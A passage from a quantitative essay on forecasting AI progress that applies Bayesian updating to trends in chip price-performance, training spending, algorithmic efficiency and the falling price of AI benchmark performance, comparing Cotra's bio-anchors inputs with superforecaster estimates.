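Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* (2026), the source of the last row, adjusts for number format and weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A three-year series that contains one such switch is weak evidence about the long-run rate, and the published interval is probably too narrow. The first and last quarters alone imply a doubling time of about 2.1 years. Epoch AI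 also uses procurement costs for Google's and Amazon's chips but sale prices for Nvidia's, so a shift in spending between them would change the average even if no chip improved. Epoch AI had earlier reported that leading AI chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, which is a doubling time of 2.6 years.

### Updating two priors

Suppose one forecaster starts from Moore's law, with g₀ = 0.35, and another from the tournament's median, with g₀ = 0.17. Both use a τ of about 0.05, the width implied by the superforecasters' 90% range of 2.6 to 7.5 years for the halving time. They want to predict when $1 billion will buy 10³⁰ operations if spending and algorithms don't change. Both start from Cotra's revised figure of 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar in 2025, so price-performance must improve about 260-fold.

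The rows marked "published" use the standard errors in the previous table. The other rows assume that yearly shocks are permanent and take K = 0.23 from Farmer and Lafond's relation between noise and speed. Those for 2023–2025 also use the growth between the first and last quarters.

| Data | Error | Moore's-law prior: doubling time | Year | Tournament prior: doubling time | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
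| None | – | 2.0 years | 2041 | 4.1 years | 2058 |
| 2006–2021 | Published | 2.4 years | 2044 | 2.5 years | 2045 |
| 2006–2021 | Permanent shocks | 2.2 years | 2042 | 3.2 years | 2051 |
| 2023–2025 | Published | 1.9 years | 2040 | 2.6 years | 2046 |
| 2023–2025 | Permanent shocks | 2.0 years | 2041 | 3.7 years | 2055 |

Fifteen years of data nearly end the forecasters' disagreement if the published error for the 470 GPUs is right. If shocks are permanent, however, each prior carries as much weight as 21 years of data, and their forecasts remain nine years apart, or about fifteen for a target of 10³² operations.

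For the tournament prior, the second and third rows count some evidence twice, because the forecasters could have looked up GPU prices before they answered. Only the 2023–2025 data are new to them. With a wider prior (τ = 0.15), which seems more reasonable given how much the rival estimates vary, the 2006–2021 data bring the two doubling times to 2.4 and 2.6 years even if shocks are permanent.

Cotra's model does not include this uncertainty. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that she spent most of her time on the compute requirement and relatively little on the trends. Marius Hobbhahn, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, considered the model overconfident because it uses single values for the price halving time and algorithmic efficiency. For the tournament prior with fifteen years of data and permanent shocks,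 uncertainty about g alone would give a 95% range from 2044 to 2065.

Any of these dates could be too early if progress in chips stops. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* uses the physical limits of transistors to project that GPU progress will end between about 2027 and 2035, unless a new kind of hardware takes over. With a 2.5-year doubling time, price-performance would improve only 16-fold by 2035, far less than 260-fold. Cotra expected that new technology, perhaps optical computing, would eventually allow progress to resume.

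### The tournament's inputs in Cotra's model

Hadshar put the superforecasters' medians into Cotra's model and left her compute requirement unchanged.

| Input or result | Cotra | Tournament superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar, 2025 (tournament: 2024) | 4 × 10¹⁷, revised to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2022 | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Halving time of computing price | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Largest training run, 2025 (tournament: 2024) | $1 billion | $35 million |
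| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of computation required | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Probability that training is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| The same by 2100 | 78% | 60% |
| Median date | 2050 | about 2090 |

The growth rate of spending mattered most, followed by the price halving time. In a rough calculation of the computation affordable in 2050, replacing only Cotra's spending growth with the tournament's reduces the amount about 65-fold. Replacing only the price halving time reduces it 15-fold, and replacing only the starting budget has a similar effect. The smaller starting budget matters less later, because spending still reaches the 1% limit within about another fifteen years, while the difference in prices keeps growing. The tournament's faster efficiency gains partly offset these reductions, but Cotra's limits on the total gain restrict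 this offset.

The superforecasters would probably have rejected Cotra's model. With their inputs, it gives a 35% probability of transformative AI by 2070, but when the organisers asked them directly, their median was 3.75%. The survey's definition was also less demanding than Cotra's. It required only one year of 15% economic growth, while hers requires an economy that doubles every two and a half years, which is growth of about 32% a year. The tournament's inputs are therefore useful for testing how much the trends matter in Cotra's model, but they are a poor guide to what the superforecasters believed about AI.

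### When the price trend moves the date

If each trend is exponential, the growth rates add and the time to close a gap is

t = ln(gap)/(g_price + g_spending + g_efficiency).

A small change Δg in the price trend changes t by about −ln(gap) × Δg/G², where G is the sum of the three rates. The effect is proportional to the number of orders of magnitude still to cover and inversely proportional to the square of total growth. The table shows this for price halving times of 2.5 and 4.1 years, leaving out efficiency gains.

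| Spending | 1,000-fold gap: 2.5 years | 4.1 years | Million-fold gap: 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 25 years | 41 years | 50 years | 82 years |
| Doubles every 8.4 years | 19 years | 27 years | 38 years | 55 years |
| Doubles every 2.5 years | 12 years | 15 years | 25 years | 31 years |
| Triples every year | 5.0 years | 5.4 years | 10.0 years | 10.9 years |

The choice of price trend moves the million-fold date by 32 years if spending is constant, but by less than one year if spending triples every year.

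Recent growth has been close to the last row. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, the computing power of the largest training systems is growing about 3.55× a year, or g = 1.27. Even at Epoch AI's newest estimate, chip price-performance would account for less than a third of that.

But spending cannot triple every year for a decade. If it triples every year for five years and then stays constant, the million-fold gap would take 30 years to close with a 2.5-year halving time and 49 years with a 4.1-year one. The price trend again moves the date by nearly two decades, because most of the remaining gap has to close after spending stops growing. The choice between the two price trends therefore matters mainly to forecasters who expect transformative AI after spending levels off.

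### Which inputs were wrong

Cotra's price trend has held up well, but in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) she concluded that her figure for operations per dollar in 2020 had been nearly ten times too low. The A100 was better than the chip she had used as a reference, large companies paid less than the rental price she had assumed, and developers were using a larger share of each chip's capacity. She left the 2.5-year doubling time unchanged, so a tenfold error in the level equals about eight years of progress, more than the difference between most of the posterior dates above. She also moved her median for transformative AI to 2040, mainly for other reasons, such as deciding that AI able to automate most AI research would be enough.

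The tournament's price forecast did worse. The superforecasters expected 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar in 2024, but Epoch AI's 2023 dataset already included a chip with 4.2 × 10¹⁸, six times as many. Their 4.1-year halving time also lies outside every interval in the table of chip data, although their forecast runs to 2050 and a later slowdown could still make it right. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* uses the shortest halving time from the tournament, 2.6 years, partly because the short-term forecasts had been so far off.

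The spending data contradicted the tournament's forecasts most clearly. The superforecasters' inputs imply a largest training run of about $300 million in 2050, and Hadshar reports that by 2023 developers had already exceeded the $35 million forecast for 2024. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. That figure covers the whole company's computing, not a single training run, but growth this fast is hard to reconcile with a doubling time of 8.4 years.

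Astral Codex Ten says Cotra's spending forecast was fairly close. That seems fair for the period up to 2025, when she expected rapid growth. But she expected growth to slow after that, with spending taking at least two years to double, and so far it has not. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI.

Her largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, the input she had spent the least time on. Astral Codex Ten compares her assumed improvement of about 30% a year with a later estimate of 200%. With this and smaller errors corrected, effective compute (physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grew 10.7× a year instead of the 3.6× she had expected. With the corrected inputs, a 2023 version of the model that also allows AI to speed up AI research gives a date of about 2030. When effective compute grows 10.7× a year, lengthening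 the price halving time from 1.7 to 4.1 years would delay a million-fold increase by only about eight months.

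## Algorithmic efficiency and disagreement between estimates

Algorithmic efficiency, the source of Cotra's largest error, is also the input forecasters have the worst data on. They can look up a chip's price and speed, but they have to infer algorithmic efficiency by comparing models of different ages and sizes. Since 2020, researchers have published estimates of its growth ranging from about 1.6× to 60× a year.

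### From image recognition to language models

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gave the first widely used estimate. Hernandez and Brown re-implemented image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. The requirement fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months (g = 0.52). The halving time was 17 months for a harder target, the accuracy of the later model ResNet-50.

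The choice of target can matter much more than this. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found a halving time of 7.7 months for models that classify 60% of images correctly, but 0.67 months at 88%. They therefore fitted one statistical model to about a hundred systems at all accuracy levels. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* gives the result as nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

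Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same approach to text. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss (its average error in predicting the next piece of text) from its size and training data. They then added a time trend:

L = E + A/(N·e^(g_N·t))^α + B/(M·e^(g_M·t))^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, M the amount of training data and t the number of years since a reference date. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became, although most versions of the fit omit it. The exponentials increase the effect of each parameter and each piece of data as methods improve. Training compute is roughly 6NM, so the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is g = g_N + g_M.

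The fit estimates β from how loss falls with more data, and the product β × g_M from how loss falls over time. Dividing the product by β gives g_M, so an estimate of β that is too low makes progress look too fast.

Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023 with scores on three standard text collections, but only about 231 had all the information needed. They compared around 90 versions of the equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3. Combining the different versions gave 7.5 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5, and they summarise the result as about eight months. The intervals are wide partly because compute and algorithms improved together, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

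### Two priors and the 2024 estimate

Suppose a sceptical forecaster expects the required computation to halve every two years, the fast end of Cotra's range, and an optimistic one expects it to halve every four months. Both use a lognormal prior with ω = 0.5, which puts about two-thirds of the probability within a factor of 1.65 of the median. An interval for the halving time, put on the logarithmic scale, gives the standard error of ln g directly.

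The next table updates both priors on four published versions of the 2024 estimate. The last, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, was recalculated with newer data and puts growth at 3× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×. The posterior columns are illustrative.

| Version | Halving time (interval) | Standard error of ln g | Weight on data | Sceptic's posterior median | Optimist's posterior median |
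|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 8 months (95%: 5 to 14) | 0.26 | 78% | 10.1 months | 6.9 months |
| Preferred fit | 6.1 months (90%: 3.3 to 11.3) | 0.37 | 64% | 10.0 months | 5.2 months |
| All versions combined | 7.5 months (95%: 1.7 to 22.5) | 0.66 | 37% | 15.7 months | 5.0 months |
| Recalculated | 7.6 months (95%: 2.0 to 20.5) | 0.59 | 41% | 14.9 months | 5.2 months |

Updating on the preprint's estimate would nearly end the disagreement between the sceptic and the optimist, but updating on the combined estimate would not, even though the two central estimates are close. With the combined estimate, the prior still has 63% of the weight after a study of eleven years of models. The sceptic would then expect a thousandfold efficiency gain to take 13 years, and the optimist about four. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives growth of roughly 2–6× a year, which is close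 to the preprint's interval. A forecaster who used that range would be much too confident if the later intervals are right.

### What newer studies found

Most later studies of published models found faster progress. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on a single capability scale based on their scores on 38 benchmarks. They used three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe, to estimate how much capability rises with compute, and attributed the remaining improvement at the frontier to better algorithms and data. They estimated this progress at 6× a year, but the central estimate was 4× with one family and 20× with another.

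Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, instead tracked the model that reached each capability level with the least training compute. A weighted average of the trends gives an efficiency gain of 60× a year. Epoch AI lists the median as 16× and Scher's overall guess as 20×. It also lists an estimate of 3× by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025).

These growth rates seem too high for the algorithms alone. At 10× a year, efficiency would have improved a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two models with fairly similar designs. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that better training data explains most of the gain. Developers now filter their data heavily and generate some of it with larger models. The usual estimates leave out the computation of training those larger models, so they overstate the total saving.

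Another explanation is that some innovations help large models more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed innovations from a small language model one at a time. Most improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and together they improved it by less than a factor of ten. The exception was the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, whose advantage over the older LSTM architecture grew with compute.

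This change produced an efficiency gain of 352× when extrapolated to the scale of 2023. A better balance between model size and data added another 3.7×. The total gain was 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year since 2012, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is long, from LSTM experiments that used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations to the 2023 scale of about 10²².

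Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the gains from better data and better training recipes by training models from scratch, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. They combined a typical public recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Multiplying these would give 44×, but the 2025 recipe and dataset together gave only about 15×, or 1.57× a year. They think their figure is low partly because their models were too small to benefit from many innovations.

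### Pooling the estimates

A forecaster could average these results, giving each a weight of 1/s². This assumes that all the studies measure the same growth rate and differ only through the errors in their published intervals. A random-effects model allows for a further difference between studies, with standard deviation δ:

xᵢ ~ N(θ, sᵢ² + δ²), where xᵢ = ln gᵢ and θ is the average across studies.

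This is the hierarchical model used earlier to pool technologies, applied here to studies of a single quantity. Each study now gets a weight of 1/(sᵢ² + δ²), so a very precise study can no longer dominate the combined estimate.

To estimate δ, the forecaster first calculates the average x̄ with the simple weights Wᵢ = 1/sᵢ². She then adds up the squared disagreements, Q = ΣWᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)². If the published errors were the only source of disagreement, Q would average n − 1 for n studies. The excess gives

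δ² = (Q − (n − 1))/(ΣWᵢ − ΣWᵢ²/ΣWᵢ).

The illustration below uses five estimates for language-model training.

| Study | Growth per year (interval) | Standard error of ln g | Weight, δ = 0 | Weight, δ = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, recalculated | 3× (95%: 1.5 to 64) | 0.59 | 3% | 17% |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6× (95%: 2 to 50) | 0.44 | 6% | 21% |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3× (95%: 2 to 40) | 0.43 | 6% | 21% |
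| Scher, overall guess | 20× (80%: 2 to 200) | 0.79 | 2% | 13% |
| Patel and Han | 1.57× (one standard deviation: 1.49 to 1.65) | 0.11 | 84% | 28% |

Q is 18.7, compared with an expected value of 4. Disagreement this large would happen by chance about once in a thousand times, and it implies δ = 0.74. The simple average is 1.7× a year, with a standard error of 0.10, and is determined almost entirely by Patel and Han's small models. The random-effects average is 3.0× a year, with a standard error of 0.39, which corresponds to a halving time of 7.7 months.

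The pooled standard error is more than three times Patel and Han's and barely below 0.43, the standard error of the most precise study of published models. The pooled 95% interval runs from 1.7× to 10× a year. Using a t-distribution, which is safer with only five studies, widens the interval to between 1.4× and 25×. Even this may be too narrow, because some studies share Epoch AI's compute data.

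The four studies of published models do not disagree significantly with one another (their Q is 1.7, when 3 would be expected by chance). The excess disagreement comes from adding an experiment. Agreement among the four studies only weakly supports any particular growth rate, because their intervals are wide.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled a different set of four estimates and got g = 0.92, with a range of 0.42 to 2.02. On a logarithmic scale, this range is almost as wide as the pooled interval above. Tadepalli uses the estimate to ask whether AI research could keep accelerating without more computing power or human researchers. In the model, this requires efficiency to grow faster than research effort, among other conditions. The central estimate of 0.92 is only slightly above the growth rate of research effort, 0.86. Acceleration occurs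 in 49% of simulations overall. The share is 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

### Why more models would not settle it

Adding models to a dataset reduces sampling error but does not correct an equation with the wrong form. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the 2024 equation gives every developer the same algorithms in a given year. In reality, some have better methods than others, and they choose how much data to use partly on that basis. If developers with better methods need less data, the fit underestimates the benefit of data and attributes too much of the improvement to time.

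Progress could instead be underestimated if the developers with the best methods have the most data. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year appeared as 93% when the correlation between data and hidden quality was −0.5, and as 16.5% when it was +0.5. β was about 0.37 in controlled experiments, but Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. Taken at face value, this gap means Ho and colleagues overstated the growth rate about ninefold and the true halving time is nearly six years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, since the experiments and the historical data differ in other ways.

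Scale-dependent innovations cause a similar problem. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as compute to the power 0.35. If compute grows 4.1× a year, the measured advantage grows at a log rate of 0.35 × ln 4.1 = 0.49, or 63% a year, even if nobody invents anything. This matches the growth Gundlach and colleagues calculate when they compare modern models with LSTMs. When they compare the same models with ordinary transformers, they find no growth.

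A forecaster using the 2024 equation would attribute the 63% gain to the passage of time and expect it to continue even if compute growth slowed. In this example, however, slowing compute growth to 2.5× a year would reduce the gain to 38%.

The two approaches give very different values for the same innovation. With constant exponents, Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer gave an 8.4× efficiency gain at 10²² operations, while Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a gain of 352× at about the same scale. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents change over time. These predicted the models left out of the fit almost as well as the preferred version did, so the data do not clearly favor either form.

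More recent work is divided. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers the evidence for scale dependence conclusive. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found no statistically significant change over time in the benefit of extra compute. But all the estimated changes were positive, and the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect.

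If the equation is wrong, more data of the same kind can make a forecast worse. Four times as many models would roughly halve the preferred fit's standard error and raise its weight against the two priors from 64% to 88%, which would bring the forecasts closer together but around a biased estimate. Experiments at larger scales would help more, because researchers would choose the compute and algorithms themselves.

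### Different quantities or unreliable estimates

The estimates may disagree because the studies measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three estimates agree on halving times of six to eight months only by coincidence. One of them, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is about 3× a year for running models, and the other two concern training them. Scher's figure covers catching up with existing capabilities, which is easier when a developer can learn from a larger model. Patel and Han exclude synthetic data and the training that follows a model's main run. Epoch AI includes that later training in its guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

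The disagreement may instead mean that the estimates are unreliable. The Llama results support this reading, because the 4× and 20× figures came from the same paper and used the same capability scale and definition of progress. Trends fitted to only a few models can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, algorithmic efficiency would grow more than 200 million times in a year.

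Both readings are probably partly right, but they affect a forecast differently. If the studies are all imperfect measurements of the rate the forecaster needs, and their biases are independent and cancel on average, she can use the pooled standard error of 0.39. The sceptic's halving time is then about 12 months and the optimist's is six months.

If each study measures a different quantity and the forecaster needs yet another, she also has to include δ, which raises the standard error to 0.84. The sceptic's halving time is then about 18 months and the optimist's is 4.7 months, further apart than after the 2024 estimate alone. A forecaster who knows which quantity she needs can do better by giving most of the weight to studies that measured it. For the largest training runs, she would give less weight to Patel and Han's estimate, which comes from small models, even though its interval is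 by far the narrowest.

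## The falling price of AI performance and data far outside the prior

The price of a given level of AI performance falls when algorithms improve, when chips get cheaper and when AI companies accept lower profits. Epoch AI's latest estimate is that this price falls by a factor of 13 each year, or g = 2.56. That is about three times the growth rate of DNA sequencing, the fastest of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies. A forecaster with a prior based on ordinary technologies would have thought such a rate almost impossible, so she has to decide whether to distrust the prior or the data.

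### Epoch AI's price estimates

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, define the "price of thought" as the cost for an AI system to reach a given benchmark score. They looked for the cheapest way to reach each score at different dates over three years, using five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Coarser evidence suggests that the price was falling at a similar rate as far back as November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3.

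| Price series | Fall per quarter | Fall per year | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 47% | 13× | 2.56 |
| Game-based puzzles | 39–43% | 7–10× | 2.0–2.2 |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16–19× | 2.8–2.9 |
| Performance level just reached | 66% | 75× | 4.3 |
| The same level two years later | 32% | 4.7× | 1.5 |

The last two rows show that the price decline slows after a performance level is first reached. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. The slowdown matters for long forecasts. For example, a millionfold fall would take 5.4 years at a constant 13× a year, but about seven if g declined steadily from 4.3 to 1.5 over two years and then stayed there.

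In their main example, the price fell much faster than average. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 a question, so the price had fallen 725-fold. At 13× a year, it would have fallen only about 47-fold.

Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of AI performance has fallen four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing, six times as fast as that of computing, 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries and 54 times as fast as that of electricity in the century to 1973. If these are ratios of growth rates, they imply a g of about 0.64, 0.43, 0.14 and 0.05 for the older technologies, in line with the collections behind the prior.

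In 2025, Epoch AI estimated faster and more varied price declines. For each of six benchmarks, it found the cheapest model that matched a given score at each date, then fitted a line to the logarithm of the price per token (a short piece of text). Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. Using only models from 2024 onwards raised the median to 200.

Some of these trends rest on very little data. The 900× figure comes from four models released between May and December 2024. Over that period, the price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond fell from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens. As an illustration, refitting the line to those four prices gives a standard error of 1.7 for g. With two degrees of freedom, the 95% interval is wide enough to include rising prices.

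### A compromise that neither source supports

Suppose the forecaster uses a normal prior with the mean and spread of the patent-based improvement rates, g₀ = 0.19 and τ = 0.26. The measured rate of 2.56 is about nine prior standard deviations above the mean. A reasonable assumption for the standard error is s = 0.5, which gives a 95% interval of 4.9× to 35× a year and covers the differences between benchmarks.

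The weight on the data is then w = 0.26²/(0.26² + 0.5²) = 0.21, and the posterior mean is

0.79 × 0.19 + 0.21 × 2.56 = 0.70,

a twofold fall each year. This is 1.9 standard deviations above the prior mean and 3.7 standard errors below the measurement. If past technologies are a good guide, 2× a year is too fast, and if Epoch AI's measurement is roughly right, it is much too slow. Yet the 95% interval is only 1.3× to 3.2×, so the forecaster would be confident in a value that she had no good reason to believe.

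The earlier test for a prior-data conflict, called a prior predictive check, would have warned her. In general she can run it by simulating slopes from the prior and the measurement error. With normal distributions she can skip the simulation, because the slopes have a standard deviation of √(0.26² + 0.5²) = 0.56. The observed slope is 4.2 of these standard deviations above the mean, and the chance of one at least that high is about 1 in 80,000. (The earlier figure of nine standard deviations exaggerates the conflict because it ignores measurement error.)

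If the check fails, the prior, the error model or both are probably wrong. A forecaster who widens her prior until the data look plausible is using the data twice. Starting with a prior that allows for surprises is safer.

### Priors with heavier tails

The tails of Student's t-distribution get heavier as its degrees of freedom, ν, decrease. To see why this matters, consider how strongly each prior pulls the estimate back towards g₀. The pull is the slope of the logarithm of the prior density:

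normal: (g − g₀)/τ²

Student-t: (ν + 1)(g − g₀)/(ντ² + (g − g₀)²).

The more extreme a measurement is, the more strongly a normal prior pulls the estimate back toward its center. A t prior's pull is strongest at a distance of τ√ν from its center, which is 0.45 here with ν = 3, and weakens beyond that. At a distance of 2, the pull is 30 under the normal prior and 1.9 under the t prior.

The posterior under a t prior has to be calculated numerically. The table shows the results for priors with the same centre and scale, and for the lognormal prior fitted earlier to the patent-based rates.

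| Prior | Chance of a measured slope of 2.56 or more | Posterior mean of g | Fall per year | Years for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 in 80,000 | 0.70 | 2.0× | 9.9 |
| Student-t, ν = 10 | 1 in 23,000 | 1.11 | 3.0× | 6.2 |
| Student-t, ν = 5 | 1 in 3,200 | 1.67 | 5.3× | 4.1 |
| Student-t, ν = 3 | 1 in 520 | 2.01 | 7.5× | 3.4 |
| Student-t, ν = 1 | 1 in 27 | 2.32 | 10× | 3.0 |
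| Lognormal, median 0.12, ω = 0.94 | 1 in 1,200 | 2.01 | 7.5× | 3.4 |

Epoch AI has argued that the high cost of running new AI capabilities may not last, because the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls so quickly. Whether it lasts three years or ten depends here entirely on the tails of the prior.

Some of the difference arises because the t prior is wider. With ν = 3 and a scale of 0.26, its standard deviation is 0.45. But a normal prior with that standard deviation would still give an estimate of only 3.5× a year. The difference grows with more extreme data. If the measured fall were 100× a year, the estimate would be 3.1× under the original normal prior and about 80× under the t prior with ν = 3.

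When prior and data are far apart, the posterior tends to stay close to whichever has the lighter tails. With a heavy-tailed prior, it stays close to the data, because a very unusual technology is then more plausible than a very large measurement error. Dawid's *Posterior Expectations for Large Observations* (1973) is a standard reference for this behaviour, and O'Hagan and Pericchi's *Bayesian Heavy-Tailed Models and Conflict Resolution* (2012) reviews later work.

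If the forecaster instead keeps the normal prior but gives the measurement error a t-distribution with ν = 3, she treats 2.56 as an outlier, and her estimate is 1.3× a year. Her choice of which distribution gets the heavy tails therefore depends on whether she thinks the prior or the measurement is more likely to be badly wrong.

### A small chance that AI is different

A mixture prior like the earlier one makes that judgment explicit. Here the forecaster might give 99% of the probability to the normal prior for ordinary technologies and 1% to a prior for AI being unlike them, which has the same mean but a standard deviation of 2.

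Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on the second case by the ratio of the observed slope's probability under that case to its probability under the first. With s = 0.5, this ratio is about 1,000, so odds of 1 to 99 become about 10 to 1. The exact width of the second distribution matters little, since a standard deviation of 1 gives a ratio of 380 and one of 5 gives 720.

The next table shows how quickly the weight grows if the measured slope stays at 2.56, yearly shocks are permanent and s reaches 0.5 after three years.

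| Years of data | s | Ratio | Weight on "different", starting from 0.1% | From 1% | From 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 7 | 0.7% | 7% | 44% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 98 | 9% | 50% | 92% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1,000 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 8,000 | 89% | 99% | 99.9% |

Each extra year of data multiplies the odds by roughly ten. After three years, a forecaster who started at 1% would estimate a fall of 9.7× a year. One who started at 0.1% would have a posterior mean of 4.8× a year, but she should not report the mean alone, because half of her posterior probability is near 2× and half is near 11×, with very little near the mean.

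### Reasons to doubt the data

The mixture above leaves out the possibility that the price series is misleading. Suppose the forecaster also gives a 5% probability to a large bias in the series, with a standard deviation of 2. Such a bias would explain a slope of 2.56 as well as an unusual technology would. After three years of data, her probabilities are 82% for a biased series, 16% for AI being different and under 2% for an ordinary technology with an accurate series. The slope makes the ordinary case unlikely, but the odds of a biased series against AI being different stay at five to one. She needs evidence about the measurements to change those odds.

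Prices include profit margins, and companies may be cutting those margins or selling at a loss. Fortune (2026) reports that AI companies have been forced to lower prices and that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. If the GPQA example uses the reduced price, that cut accounts for a factor of five in the 725-fold fall. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* finds that prices fell less steeply for open-licence models than for all models. Many providers can compete to run an open model, so its margins are probably thin. The less steep fall for these models therefore suggests that shrinking margins explain some of the overall fall.

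Epoch AI found no clear evidence in 2025 that lower margins had driven prices down. Even if margins had fallen from 80% of the price to zero over three years, that would have cut prices only fivefold, leaving a fall of 7.6× a year to explain. Margins matter more for forecasts, because a company that has given up its profit can't cut prices that way again.

Benchmark scores may also overstate what cheap models can do. Developers may train on leaked questions or design their training around a test, so that a small model can match a larger one's score without being as useful. Epoch AI says that designing training around tests seems to have become more common since 2024, when the fastest price trends it found also began.

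Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated how the list price per token changed at constant capability, using a capability scale built from many benchmarks. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on the scale showed signs consistent with leaked questions. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but it reduced the estimated yearly fall in log price by 0.40 to 0.51 under two of three ways of handling measurement error. Under the third, the change was smaller and not statistically significant.

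It is unclear how to apply this correction to Epoch AI's figure. Subtracting 0.5 from 2.56 leaves a fall of about 8× a year. But Zhu's rate fell by more than half under those two methods, and reducing Epoch AI's figure by the same proportion would leave a fall of only about 3× a year. Roodman and Bye acknowledge that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy but think their numbers are reasonably representative.

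A third concern is that people notice the steepest series. This is a good reason to discount the 900× trend, whose standard error would give it only 2% of the weight against the normal prior. It is a weaker objection to the 13× average, because even the slowest fall among the five benchmarks, 7× a year, is above the prior's mean by almost seven of its standard deviations.

Selection could also have happened earlier, when forecasters chose to study AI because it was improving so fast. The lognormal distribution fitted to the 1,757 rates from Singh and colleagues implies that about one technology should have a g of 2.56 or more, and the fastest predicted rate is 2.29. An extreme rate is therefore less surprising for a technology chosen for its speed, and AI could belong to the same population as the other technologies and be its fastest member.

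Other studies find slower price falls, which may be the strongest reason for caution. *The Price of Progress* puts the fall at 5–10× a year for a given level of benchmark performance. Zhu's main estimate, for January 2025 to July 2026, is only 0.51 a year in logs, a fall of about 40%, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.89. This is close enough to the prior not to conflict with it. Updating the same normal prior on this estimate gives g = 0.39, or 1.5× a year. At that rate, a thousandfold fall would take 18 years.

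Roodman and Bye's estimate follows the cheapest way to reach a given score, while Zhu's averages over all the models on sale, including expensive ones that few people may choose. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, Zhu's approach gives a g of 1.94, or 3.07 when popular models count for more. But when Zhu tracked the cheapest model above a fixed capability level, which is closer to Epoch AI's method, the price per token fell by only 0.46 to 0.84 a year in logs, depending on the level.

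Prices per token don't capture any savings from models that need fewer tokens for the same task. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task, but the result was inconclusive. The analysis covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data, so it could not test the 13× figure. A forecaster estimating the lowest price of reaching a fixed score should still rely mainly on Epoch AI's estimate, with a heavy-tailed prior. For the average price of AI services, Zhu's index is the better starting point, and whether the prior has heavy tails hardly matters.

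## AI time horizons and the prior on the shape of the trend

Benchmark prices show how cheaply AI can do something it could already do. To forecast what AI will be able to do next, many people extrapolate time horizons. Like the price series, the time-horizon record is short and steep, but here the growth rate is easier to estimate than the shape of the trend. Several curves fit the past data about equally well, yet their forecasts of when AI will reach a given time horizon differ by years.

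### How METR measures a time horizon

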